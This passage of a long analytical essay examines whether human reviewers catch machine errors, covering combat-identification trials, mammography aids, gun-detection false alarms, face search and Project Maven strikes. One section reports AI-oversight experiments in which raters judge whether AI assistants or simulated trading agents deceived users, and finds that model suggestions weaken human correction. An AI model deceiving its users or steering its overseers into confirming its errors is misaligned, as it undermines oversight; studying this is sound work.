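as their unaided accuracy on the images with only false boxes. That is slightly below the 71% they achieved with the false boxes, so the boxes would have done no harm. Now suppose that correct boxes raised accuracy by five points. Unaided accuracy on the falsely boxed images must then have been 79%, and the false boxes cost eight points. The whole effect could be influence or shared difficulty. Every volunteer saw every image both ways, so the researchers had the data to separate the two, but they didn't report that comparison.

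In scenes with scattered trees, the volunteers took an average of 14.5 seconds to answer correctly when all the boxes were false, compared with 8.6 seconds unaided, and they felt less confident. So they weren't simply clicking on whatever was in a box. Either the false boxes made them hesitate or these images were difficult.

The truck is the part of the experiment most relevant to confirmation, because the machine drew attention to a vehicle that resembled the target. Among scattered trees, the volunteers found the launcher in only 53% of the images in which both it and the truck had boxes. They may have mistaken the truck for the launcher in the other images, but the report doesn't break down the wrong clicks by object. The box on the truck can't be the full explanation, because they found the launcher in 82% of the images in which the truck, the launcher and the van all had boxes.

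### Does a poor view make people rely more on the machine?

If operators rely more on the machine's label as the image gets worse, the label will influence them most on objects that are already hard for both operator and classifier to identify. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested this with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers shot at pop-up figures 75 to 200 metres away, which stayed up for three or four seconds unless hit. Each run included ten enemy figures in striped camouflage and five friendly ones in the standard US Army pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

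In some runs, soldiers could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown" over a headset. The device imitated a system that sends a signal to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A perfect version identified all five friends. A "60% reliable" version identified three and gave "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

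The soldiers shot at 3.4 of the five friends on average when they wore the darkest goggles and had no device. With the perfect version of the device, they never shot at a friend in any light. With the 60% version, they did about as well as with the perfect one in the clearest goggles, but significantly worse in the two darker pairs. They reported relying mostly on their eyes in the clearest goggles and mostly on the device in the darkest. Their reported reliance did not differ significantly between the 60% version and the perfect one, although they knew which they were using.

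Kogler took this as evidence that soldiers who can't see well rely on a faulty aid and shoot friends as a result. The survey answers support that, but the shooting results are less clear, because a soldier who ignored the device would also shoot more friends in the dark. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often soldiers shot at the two wrongly labelled friends with the device and without it.

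The device's errors also differ from a classifier's. The device fails to identify an ally whose transponder has a flat battery or who was never issued one, and neither problem depends on how visible the ally is. It is therefore realistic for the device's errors to be unrelated to how hard the person is to identify by sight. A program that identifies people from their appearance would presumably have made more errors in bad light, when the soldiers using it most needed help.

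*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence that distance increases the harm. The work came partly from a US Army laboratory, but the participants were 83 students and 57 online workers. They clicked on tanks in computer-generated grassland while tank icons hovered over some of the objects. The aid's only errors were missing icons for one group and icons over houses for the other. The researchers placed the tanks and the wrongly marked houses at random and varied the aid's share of correct answers from 25% to 100%.

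People whose aid wrongly marked houses as tanks were about twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank as people whose aid missed tanks. They did so more often when the marked house was far away. A distant house is a small pale shape that might be a tank, so the icon has more effect there than on a nearby house, which is not ambiguous. The researchers, not a classifier, chose which houses to mark, so the overall difference between the groups can't be due to a program picking out the most tank-like ones.

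The study measured how often a click landed on the wrong thing, not how often people caught the machine's errors. Carelessness may explain some of the wrong clicks. People spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons grew, and Monfort and colleagues suspected they were giving up. Soldiers with more at stake might persevere, but the researchers expected them to tire eventually too.

People also became more likely to accept false icons as the aid got worse, whereas the Israeli analysts marked fewer distractors when the aid was unreliable. The analysts were experts and knew the exact reliability of each aid, while Monfort and colleagues told participants only that some aids were better than others. Either difference might explain the contrast. On average, Monfort and colleagues' participants never reported trusting the aid more than themselves, even when its false icons were making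 them less accurate. Soldiers' estimates of their own reliance on the device in Kogler's survey may therefore be unreliable.

The radar images appear to fit the same pattern, but the comparison within each landscape has the same flaw as the overall comparison. On open ground, the volunteers found every launcher even when all the boxes were false, and they did worse than the unaided average only near trees.

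How an aid presents its answer matters, as does the quality of the view. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a head-mounted display helped them more than a hand-held screen when the cue was correct, but hindered them more when it pointed to a non-target. In their own experiment, 56 people searched a virtual room of 48 objects, and for one group the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. An arrow or a small map showing the target's location was more helpful overall than a picture of the target, but the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without checking.

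The picture gave participants something to compare with the object in front of them. A box drawn around a man with a hoe is more like the arrow, because it draws the operator's attention straight to him but doesn't show what a rifle would look like at that distance.

### Aids that helped, and correct advice that people ignored

An aid can also be most useful when objects are hard to see. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people in a virtual environment by day and by night. The aid highlighted people without identifying them, and it improved detection most at night. Canada's military was studying such aids to learn how effective they must be to help soldiers, according to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*.

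At night, the aid helped the soldiers notice people, which is a different task from deciding whether they are enemies. The soldiers were better at telling friends from enemies among the people the aid had highlighted than among the others, but an aid may highlight the people who are easiest to make out. Reiner and colleagues also biased the aid in some conditions, making it more likely to highlight enemies than friends, or the reverse, so that a highlight was a clue to identity. The soldiers were more willing to call a highlighted person an enemy when the aid was biased toward enemies, and less willing when it was biased toward friends, but they adjusted less than would have been ideal.

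In the dark, Kogler's soldiers shot at significantly fewer friends with the faulty 60% device than with no device, and they missed no more enemies. Friendly fire could fall even if they followed the device completely. Suppose that in the darkest goggles they shot at every "unknown" and spared every "friend". They would have shot at two friends out of five, compared with 3.4 unaided. If the two unrecognised friends were no easier to see than the rest, the soldiers' error rate on those two would have risen from 68% to 100%, while total friendly fire fell by about 40%.

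Whether that is acceptable depends on what the soldiers would do without the aid. Kogler's unaided soldiers were already shooting at figures they could barely see, so the device spared friends by identifying them. An operator who only confirms the machine's nominations gets no such benefit when a nomination is false.

In most of the earlier trials that See and colleagues reviewed, aids also improved performance. In a 1990 trial, people identified ships in infrared images with an aid that suggested a name and was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They did better with all three versions than alone. With seven classes of ship to choose from, a name that is right half the time is informative, whereas a yes-or-no nomination with the same accuracy may give the operator very little information. In a 1991 ship trial, the aid helped most when it was accurate and the image was badly distorted. In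 a 1986 radar trial, people designated the right target 67% of the time on their own, and did no better with a program that raised three false alarms per image. With one false alarm per image they were right 90% of the time, and with none, 93%.

These are gains in finding or naming real targets, so they are consistent with a low catch rate.

People also reject or overlook good advice, as the 13% disuse rate among Dzindolet and colleagues' students suggests. The Israeli analysts also found fewer targets with the least reliable aid than they would have by ignoring its rectangles. An operator who distrusted a classifier that much would catch more false nominations but reject more real targets.

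Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, cite a review which found that automation with a reliability below about 70% was worse than none, and that people often ignored its alerts. Kogler's 60% device seems to be an exception, but only because Kogler counted reliability over friends alone. The device answered "unknown" for all ten enemies, which was the best answer it could give, and "friend" for three of the five friends. Counted over all 15 targets, it was right on 13, or 87%. Setter and colleagues' 80% measures something else, the share of marked objects that were real targets. Catch rates from different trials with "80% reliable" aids therefore can't be compared until we know what the 80% refers to in each.

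The same aid may also affect operators differently. Chen and Terrence had people act as gunners in a simulated vehicle while operating a robot and answering messages. An aid prone to false alarms did more harm than one prone to misses among people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, and less harm among those who rated themselves poor at it.

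## Experiments in medicine and AI oversight in which people see the machine's answer

Most of the combat trials used simulated aids, but medical researchers have tested people with real programs. A biopsy or a later examination usually shows whether the patient had the disease, so the answer key doesn't depend on someone's reading of the same image. Many specialists can also read the same images with and without the program's output. Researchers in AI oversight, which means checking the work of AI systems for errors and harmful behaviour, have begun to run similar experiments with language models.

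### Breast X-rays on which the aid had failed

In breast screening, a specialist reads each woman's X-rays (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. The group behind the theory of readers and advisory programs described earlier also studied real readers who used R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on a printed copy of the film (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*). A previous clinical trial of the program had included few cancers that it missed, so the team assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the program had failed on 20 of them. It had put no marks on 9 and had marked 11 only in the wrong place.

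Twenty readers saw these films with the marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the previous trial. To find out whether the program had misled them or the films were unusually hard, the team had 19 other readers judge the same films without the marks. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Films | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
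| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The readers in the last column never saw the program's output, so their results show shared difficulty. They missed 10% of the cancers that the program marked correctly and 43% of the 20 on which it failed. Readers who saw the program's marks missed 61% of those 20. On these films, then, shared difficulty added about 33 percentage points to the readers' error rate, and seeing the program's output added at most 18 more.

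Six senior readers reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their comments the team concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the film. When those six are excluded, readers who saw the marks recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers who didn't see the marks.

The team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the marks also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. On a logistic scale, a reluctance strong enough to lower 90% to 81% would also lower 46% to about 29%. The observed figure was 21%, so the missing marks may explain as little as 8 points of the gap.

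The readers with the marks had all used the program in the previous trial, where it missed roughly 30% of cancers. Nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting. Operators might similarly fail to notice that a classifier makes more errors when it is used in a new region or season.

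The rows for healthy women most closely resemble confirmation, since a mark on a healthy breast is a kind of false nomination. Readers who saw such marks made the right decision 92% of the time, slightly more often than readers who didn't see them. They had good reason to discount the marks, because the program placed about two on every case. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers learned more from a film without marks than from one with them, and took the absence of marks as reassurance. If people follow whichever output has usually been right, operators would follow the nominations of a precise classifier much more readily than these readers followed the marks.

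### Help for weaker readers and harm for stronger ones

In the previous trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the marks and once without. The trial found no significant average effect of the marks. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether the marks had opposite effects that cancelled out in the average. Using only the readings without marks, they scored each reader's skill as the share of women with cancer recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it. They then used a regression to estimate how the marks changed the chance of a recall for each combination of skill and difficulty.

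With the program's marks, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, and the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. Both effects were statistically significant, but the harm is less certain. The team chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, and the six readers made only about 90 decisions on the harder cancers in each condition, so 14.5 points is about 13 decisions. Readers chosen for scoring well without the marks would also tend to score somewhat lower the next time by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader recalled. However, they found no significant effect when they looked only at the cancers the program had failed to mark, so the claim that its errors caused the harm is only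 an inference.

The evidence of shared difficulty is firmer. The program marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers correctly but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without the marks, the less skilled readers missed 10.2% of the easier cancers and 70.7% of the harder ones. If their misses were independent of the program's within each group, they would miss

(8 × 0.102 + 11 × 0.707) / 19 ≈ 45%

of the 19 cancers that the program failed to mark, and 16% of the 41 that it marked. These estimates are fairly close to the 43% and 10% that other readers missed on the new films.

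A program that gives a wrong diagnosis seems to mislead people more than one that only marks areas and leaves the diagnosis to the reader. A diagnosis is also closer to the label "armed person". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. An AI suggested a rating for each, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

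These figures don't show how often the radiologists would have been right with no suggestion, and radiologists can reasonably disagree when a scale has several grades. Still, the researchers chose which suggestions to falsify, so a real program's tendency to fail on hard films can't explain such a large drop. Experience protected these radiologists to some extent, but in the reanalysis the most skilled readers were the ones the marks appeared to harm. Nobody has shown which operators would be most easily misled.

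The effect may not be specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. An operator who hears a colleague say "rifle" before looking might be misled in the same way.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without a program's estimate of the probability of disease. When the program was uncertain, seeing its estimate made the radiologists less accurate. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues attributed the failure to benefit to the radiologists giving the program's estimates too little weight and treating them as independent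 of what they had seen themselves. The second mistake, called correlation neglect, is the one the commander made in the earlier example by counting one dark strip as two pieces of evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how far wrong a doctor can go by treating a program's answer as independent of their own. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and a program each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor and the program always respond to the same feature of the same X-ray, the chance after both flags is still 6.5%, while a doctor who neglects the correlation would believe it is 83%.

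Most cases fall between these extremes, and Amin and colleagues built a model of them. A person and a program each estimate the same quantity from a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the program's clues that the person already has. Let p be the precision of the person's own estimate, meaning 1 divided by its expected squared error, and let a be the precision of the information in the program's clues. Someone who combines the two estimates as if no clue appeared in both has an expected squared error of

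1 / (p + a) + 2λa / (p + a)².

The first term is the error they would have if the clues really didn't overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person's error alone is 1/p, so the program helps only if

a > p(2λ − 1).

Even a weak program helps when λ is below one half, because the right-hand side is then negative, but a weak program does harm when λ is above one half. With p = 2, a = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, seeing the program's estimate raises the person's error from 0.5 to 0.528, and the program would need a precision above 1.2 to help. If λ is 1, the program can't have more information than the person does, so its advice always does harm. An operator who knew about the overlap would lose nothing by seeing the program's estimate, however large λ was.

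An operator and a classifier that work from the same few pixels have a high λ. λ would be lower if the classifier used the camera's full range of greys while the operator watched compressed video. Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant as a program improves, provided it keeps using the same kind of information. A better classifier trained for the same camera might therefore overlap with the operator as much as the old one did.

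The radiologists' other mistake works in the opposite direction. A follow-up by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust factor β, which multiplies the weight a person gives the machine's evidence. A weak machine helps someone who ignores the overlap if λ is below 1 − β/2, which is again one half at full trust (β = 1).

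Kong and colleagues estimated β, the weight people give a model's answer relative to the ideal weight, from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the models only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285). At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a weak model did harm. The data barely constrained the estimate of how aware people were of the overlap, so they are much better evidence of distrust than of correlation neglect.

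Amin and colleagues' model and this one both treat errors in either direction as equally bad. When the operator should confirm only if nearly certain, double-counting is more dangerous than these thresholds imply, because it makes weak evidence look strong.

### People checking the answers of language models

The largest experiment of this kind is in AI oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (October 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Others tested reasoning or factual knowledge. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

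Working alone, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

On the test portion of the questions, the error correlation φ was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. In the tests with small photographs, online workers also corrected more of a classifier's errors than a second classifier did.

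Shi and colleagues then gave other raters help from a model. In one condition, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers, each with a short argument for it. The answers appeared in random order, and nothing marked Sonnet's top answer.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

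Seeing Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. Of about 1,370 errors, people corrected about 500 alone and 280 with the suggestions. In another condition, Gemini broke each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

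These results come from the votes of three people, whereas one operator usually confirms a target. The results for individual raters were similar. Their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by an average of 12.6 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 10.8 points with Gemini's subtasks across the eight datasets.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues call it observational because they recruited for the conditions in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. Only 11 people worked alone on the robot tasks. To decide which questions a model got wrong, the researchers used the answer it gave on its own, which could differ from what it suggested to the raters. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering on their own but not when helping people.

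Shi and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and dropping several that models had nearly solved. This made errors common enough to study, but the results provide little evidence about how people perform when a model is wrong once in a hundred times. Because the rules allowed up to 10% of the answer keys to be wrong, some apparent joint errors may be correct answers marked against a faulty key.

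Part of this evidence concerns false accusations, which resemble false nominations. In one set of reports by simulated trading agents, unaided people correctly judged 31 reports honest that Sonnet had labeled deceptive, and wrongly judged only two deceptive that Sonnet had labeled honest. One agent had received an insider tip and disclosed it to its manager. All three people who judged that report alone correctly found it honest, but all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions found it deceptive, with lower confidence on average than the first three. Shi and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but it does show that people can agree with a machine while doubting it. A system that records only "confirmed" would not capture that doubt.

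When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user had preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Either the argument for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people also found that answer more plausible.

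Shi and colleagues also tested rules that choose between the human's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing confidence. Across 260 combinations, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was better. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked, so a rule that accepted consistent answers accepted these errors. Likewise, if a targeting system sent operators only the nominations that its classifier scored low, they would not see the false nominations that it scored high.

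### Other results and the average effect

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in the same line of work, found less harm. The study, by a different team from the one that studied distorted pictures, compared online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in May. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so people working alone would have corrected a little under 30% of the model's errors.

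The team then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues read this as a sign of overreliance, but it is weaker evidence than the drop that Shi and colleagues found. The suggestions didn't measurably change the number of model errors that people corrected. People working alone answered few of these hard questions correctly, so the suggestions had little room to lower their accuracy, and the second suggestion was sometimes right. The comparison included only 122 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

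The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people helped by an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. They typically fell short of the better of the two on tasks that required a decision, and had better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

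Confirming a target is a decision, so the average result is discouraging. However, the exception for people who are more accurate than the machine may apply to an operator who clearly outperforms the classifier on ambiguous objects. As in the combat trials, overall performance does not reliably indicate how many of the machine's errors people catch.

### What carries over to targeting

Shared difficulty probably carries over to targeting, because it appeared with real machine errors in both medicine and AI oversight, among specialists as well as online raters. A φ of 0.41 would be serious for targeting. In the earlier example of 10,000 civilian objects, it would raise the number of joint errors from 122 to about 208 and lower the catch rate from 69% to 47%. But that φ comes from mostly text questions on which people and machines each erred more than a third of the time, and it may be different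 for objects seen from a drone.

The evidence on how a machine's answer influences people is harder to apply, because much of it concerns missed targets rather than false alarms. The mammogram readers did worst when the program failed to mark a cancer, which corresponds to a classifier missing a fighter. False marks on healthy breasts did no measurable harm. The best reasons to expect that a wrong "armed person" label would mislead an operator come from the study with falsified ratings and the one in which online raters made fewer corrections, but neither study separated false alarms from other errors in its main figures.

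Operators' expectations also differ from those of the readers in the mammogram experiment. Half the films in that experiment showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that readers adjust to how common they think cancers and program failures are. An operator who has confirmed fifty correct nominations in a row has more reason to trust the next one than the readers had to trust a mark. None of these experiments included a run of nearly perfect advice followed by an error.

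A radiologist who is unsure can recall the patient for tests that will usually expose a false alarm, so screening encourages radiologists to say "yes" when in doubt. An operator's equivalent of a recall is to keep the camera on the man with the hoe and look again. If the system offers only "confirm" or "reject", the safe answer in a doubtful case is "reject". These experiments provide no estimate of how often operators under time pressure would choose it.

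## Reports from systems in use: gun detection, face search and military strikes

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from news reports, official inquiries and company statements. These can show that a person confirmed a machine's mistake, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens, because organisations seldom publish the nominations their staff rejected. Staff who wrongly confirmed ten nominations would have caught 90% of the machine's false nominations if it had made 100, and 99.9% if it had made 10,000.

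Some mistakes are also never discovered. A school soon finds out that a suspected rifle was a clarinet, but after a military strike on a van, the only people who knew what was in it may be dead, and the attacker may never send anyone to check.

### Two false alarms at schools

In December 2025, an AI system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The student was wearing a military costume for a dress-up day. Police rushed to the school after an alert about a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle, and an officer searched the classrooms while the students hid.

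ZeroEyes software had flagged the image. The company says that trained employees, hired for their military or police experience, review alerts before sending them. If they did so here, a trained reviewer looked at the image of a clarinet and still sent the alert.

The image contained some sign of what the object was. During the search, dispatchers told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. They had more time than the first reviewer and may have known that the officer had found no gunman.

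ZeroEyes denies that it made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle and that it was better to send police than not to. This is a reasonable defence if a missed gunman is far worse than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the object is a gun, a the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of ignoring a real gun. Sending the alert costs (1 − p) × a on average and staying silent costs p × b, so the reviewer should send it if

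p > a / (a + b).

If ignoring a gunman is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should send any alert with more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, an operator should confirm a target only if the chance that the target is a fighter exceeds 10/11, or 91%. In the earlier example, a dark strip across a man's shoulder had a 25% chance of being a rifle. That is high enough to send a police officer to look but far too low to fire a missile, even before considering the legal rule of doubt.

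The clarinet case is therefore weaker evidence of a joint error than it first seems. The reviewer may have been sure it was a rifle, or may have thought it was probably harmless and sent the alert anyway. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that reviewers are both influenced by the computer and cautious. When a computer has flagged a gun and seconds matter, a reviewer will lean towards calling the object a weapon.

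A false alarm at a school can be dangerous because armed police arrive expecting a gunman. But the arriving officer has a much better view than the camera had and can still catch the mistake, whereas there is no similar check once a missile has been fired.

ZeroEyes also said that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That figure doesn't show what share of false alerts its reviewers caught, which would require the number of alerts they rejected and the number they wrongly sent.

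Two months before the clarinet alarm, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched a student, Taki Allen, after software from another company, Omnilert, mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun. Omnilert told the BBC that its own review team had verified the image before passing it to the school district's safety staff. The safety staff found that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert, according to a letter to families from the principal, Katie Smith. Smith didn't realise at first that they had cancelled it, and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

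Omnilert's reviewers apparently repeated the software's mistake, and the district's safety staff caught it. The police came anyway because the rejection didn't reach the person who needed it. In a trial that recorded only the safety staff's decision, this would count as a success. For a weapon system, the catch rate has to count a rejection only if it stops the attack.

Lists of AI incidents tend to obscure such differences. OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon*, an entry in a monitor of press reports, attributes the harm to a software malfunction, although one of the headlines it lists attributes it to human error. Counting such entries would not show how many reviewers confirmed a mistake and how many caught one.

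At both schools, someone who looked at the image later recognised or at least suspected the mistake. Two cases can't establish a rate, but both images seem to have been distinguishable from a picture of a gun.

### Face search and the most similar stranger

Passport offices and police forces use software to search large databases for a face. The software returns a candidate list of the faces it scores as most similar, and a member of staff decides whether any of them shows the same person. If the person isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and picking any of them is like confirming a target classifier's false nomination.

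A face search selects strangers who are hard for a reviewer to reject, and a larger database makes them harder to reject. Suppose the software's similarity scores and a reviewer's impressions of similarity both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best match among 1,000 strangers will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average for the software, and so about 1.6 above average for the reviewer. To the reviewer, that face looks more like the person being searched for than about 95% of strangers do. With the same software and reviewer, the best match among a million strangers scores about 4.9 for the software and 2.4 for the reviewer, which puts it above 99% of strangers.

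A targeting program that ranked everything in a province and forwarded the top hundred objects would have the same effect. With a fixed threshold, a larger search area would produce more false nominations, but not harder ones on average.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but highly trained facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points.

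An error could mean picking a stranger or overlooking the right person, so these figures can't be turned into catch rates. They do suggest that doing the job every day isn't enough to make officers good at it, perhaps because they seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Operators who confirm targets may get even less feedback.

More recent work shows that people also fail to correct a system's errors on easy cases. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock showed people a simulated system's answer, then asked them whether two photographs showed the same person. When the system was more than 90% accurate, its answers made people more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the system. In one version, the system erred only on pairs that people judged correctly more than 89%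 of the time without help, yet participants often failed to correct it.

Shared difficulty can't explain much of that failure, because the researchers put the errors on pairs that people find easy. This weakens the claim that confirmation removes the easy errors and leaves the dangerous ones, since a reviewer who has seen the machine's answer may miss some of both kinds.

### What soldiers noticed about early Maven

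No military has published a list of the nominations its operators rejected. The closest substitute is what people who worked with Project Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson for her 2026 book about it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, describes early algorithms that labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) adds that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong.

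These stories fit the idea that people remove the software's absurd errors, since an analyst can reject a flying school bus at a glance. But absurd errors are also the ones that people would remember. If an analyst and the software both mistook a hoe for a rifle, the analyst would not notice the error and so would not report it.

The first analysts in Somalia rejected individual detections and soon stopped using the software altogether. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked everything. The analysts started using it again only after the project sent a specialist to work alongside them.

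The specialist and the analysts also had to decide how the software should mark a person. A box leaves the person visible, but a blob can cover an object on the person's shoulder, which might or might not be a weapon. The operator would then have to trust the label, because the blob would hide the only part of the image that could show that the label was wrong.

Later reports show that many detections never became targets. *Point, click, destroy* reports that after years of improvement, Maven in Ukraine still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, or about 1,000 in an area ten kilometres square. Kraus reports that the most targets the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine in one day was 267. People or software must have discarded most of the false detections, but neither account gives the number that remained.

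One officer described agreeing with the algorithm as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be automation bias or a sensible response to a run of obvious tanks. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the accepted detections were wrong.

Manson also collected cases in which the software detected someone whom people had missed or were slow to notice. During a raid in Somalia, it detected a person hiding in bushes. In another operation, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in under a second. People and software evidently overlook different things, so the software is useful for warning an attacker that someone is near the target. However, these cases don't show whether people and software mistake the same civilians for fighters.

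### Barisha: a correct detection and a disputed target

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van on a nearby road, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maiming their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. As mentioned in the first section, Maven had reportedly detected the van, which human observers had missed. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book for Maven's part in the raid, the ground commander called in the attack after the detection.

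Barakat says the three had been working at an olive press and were driving home. The military maintains that the men were combatants, although it found no weapons (NPR, *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants*, 2020). The military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

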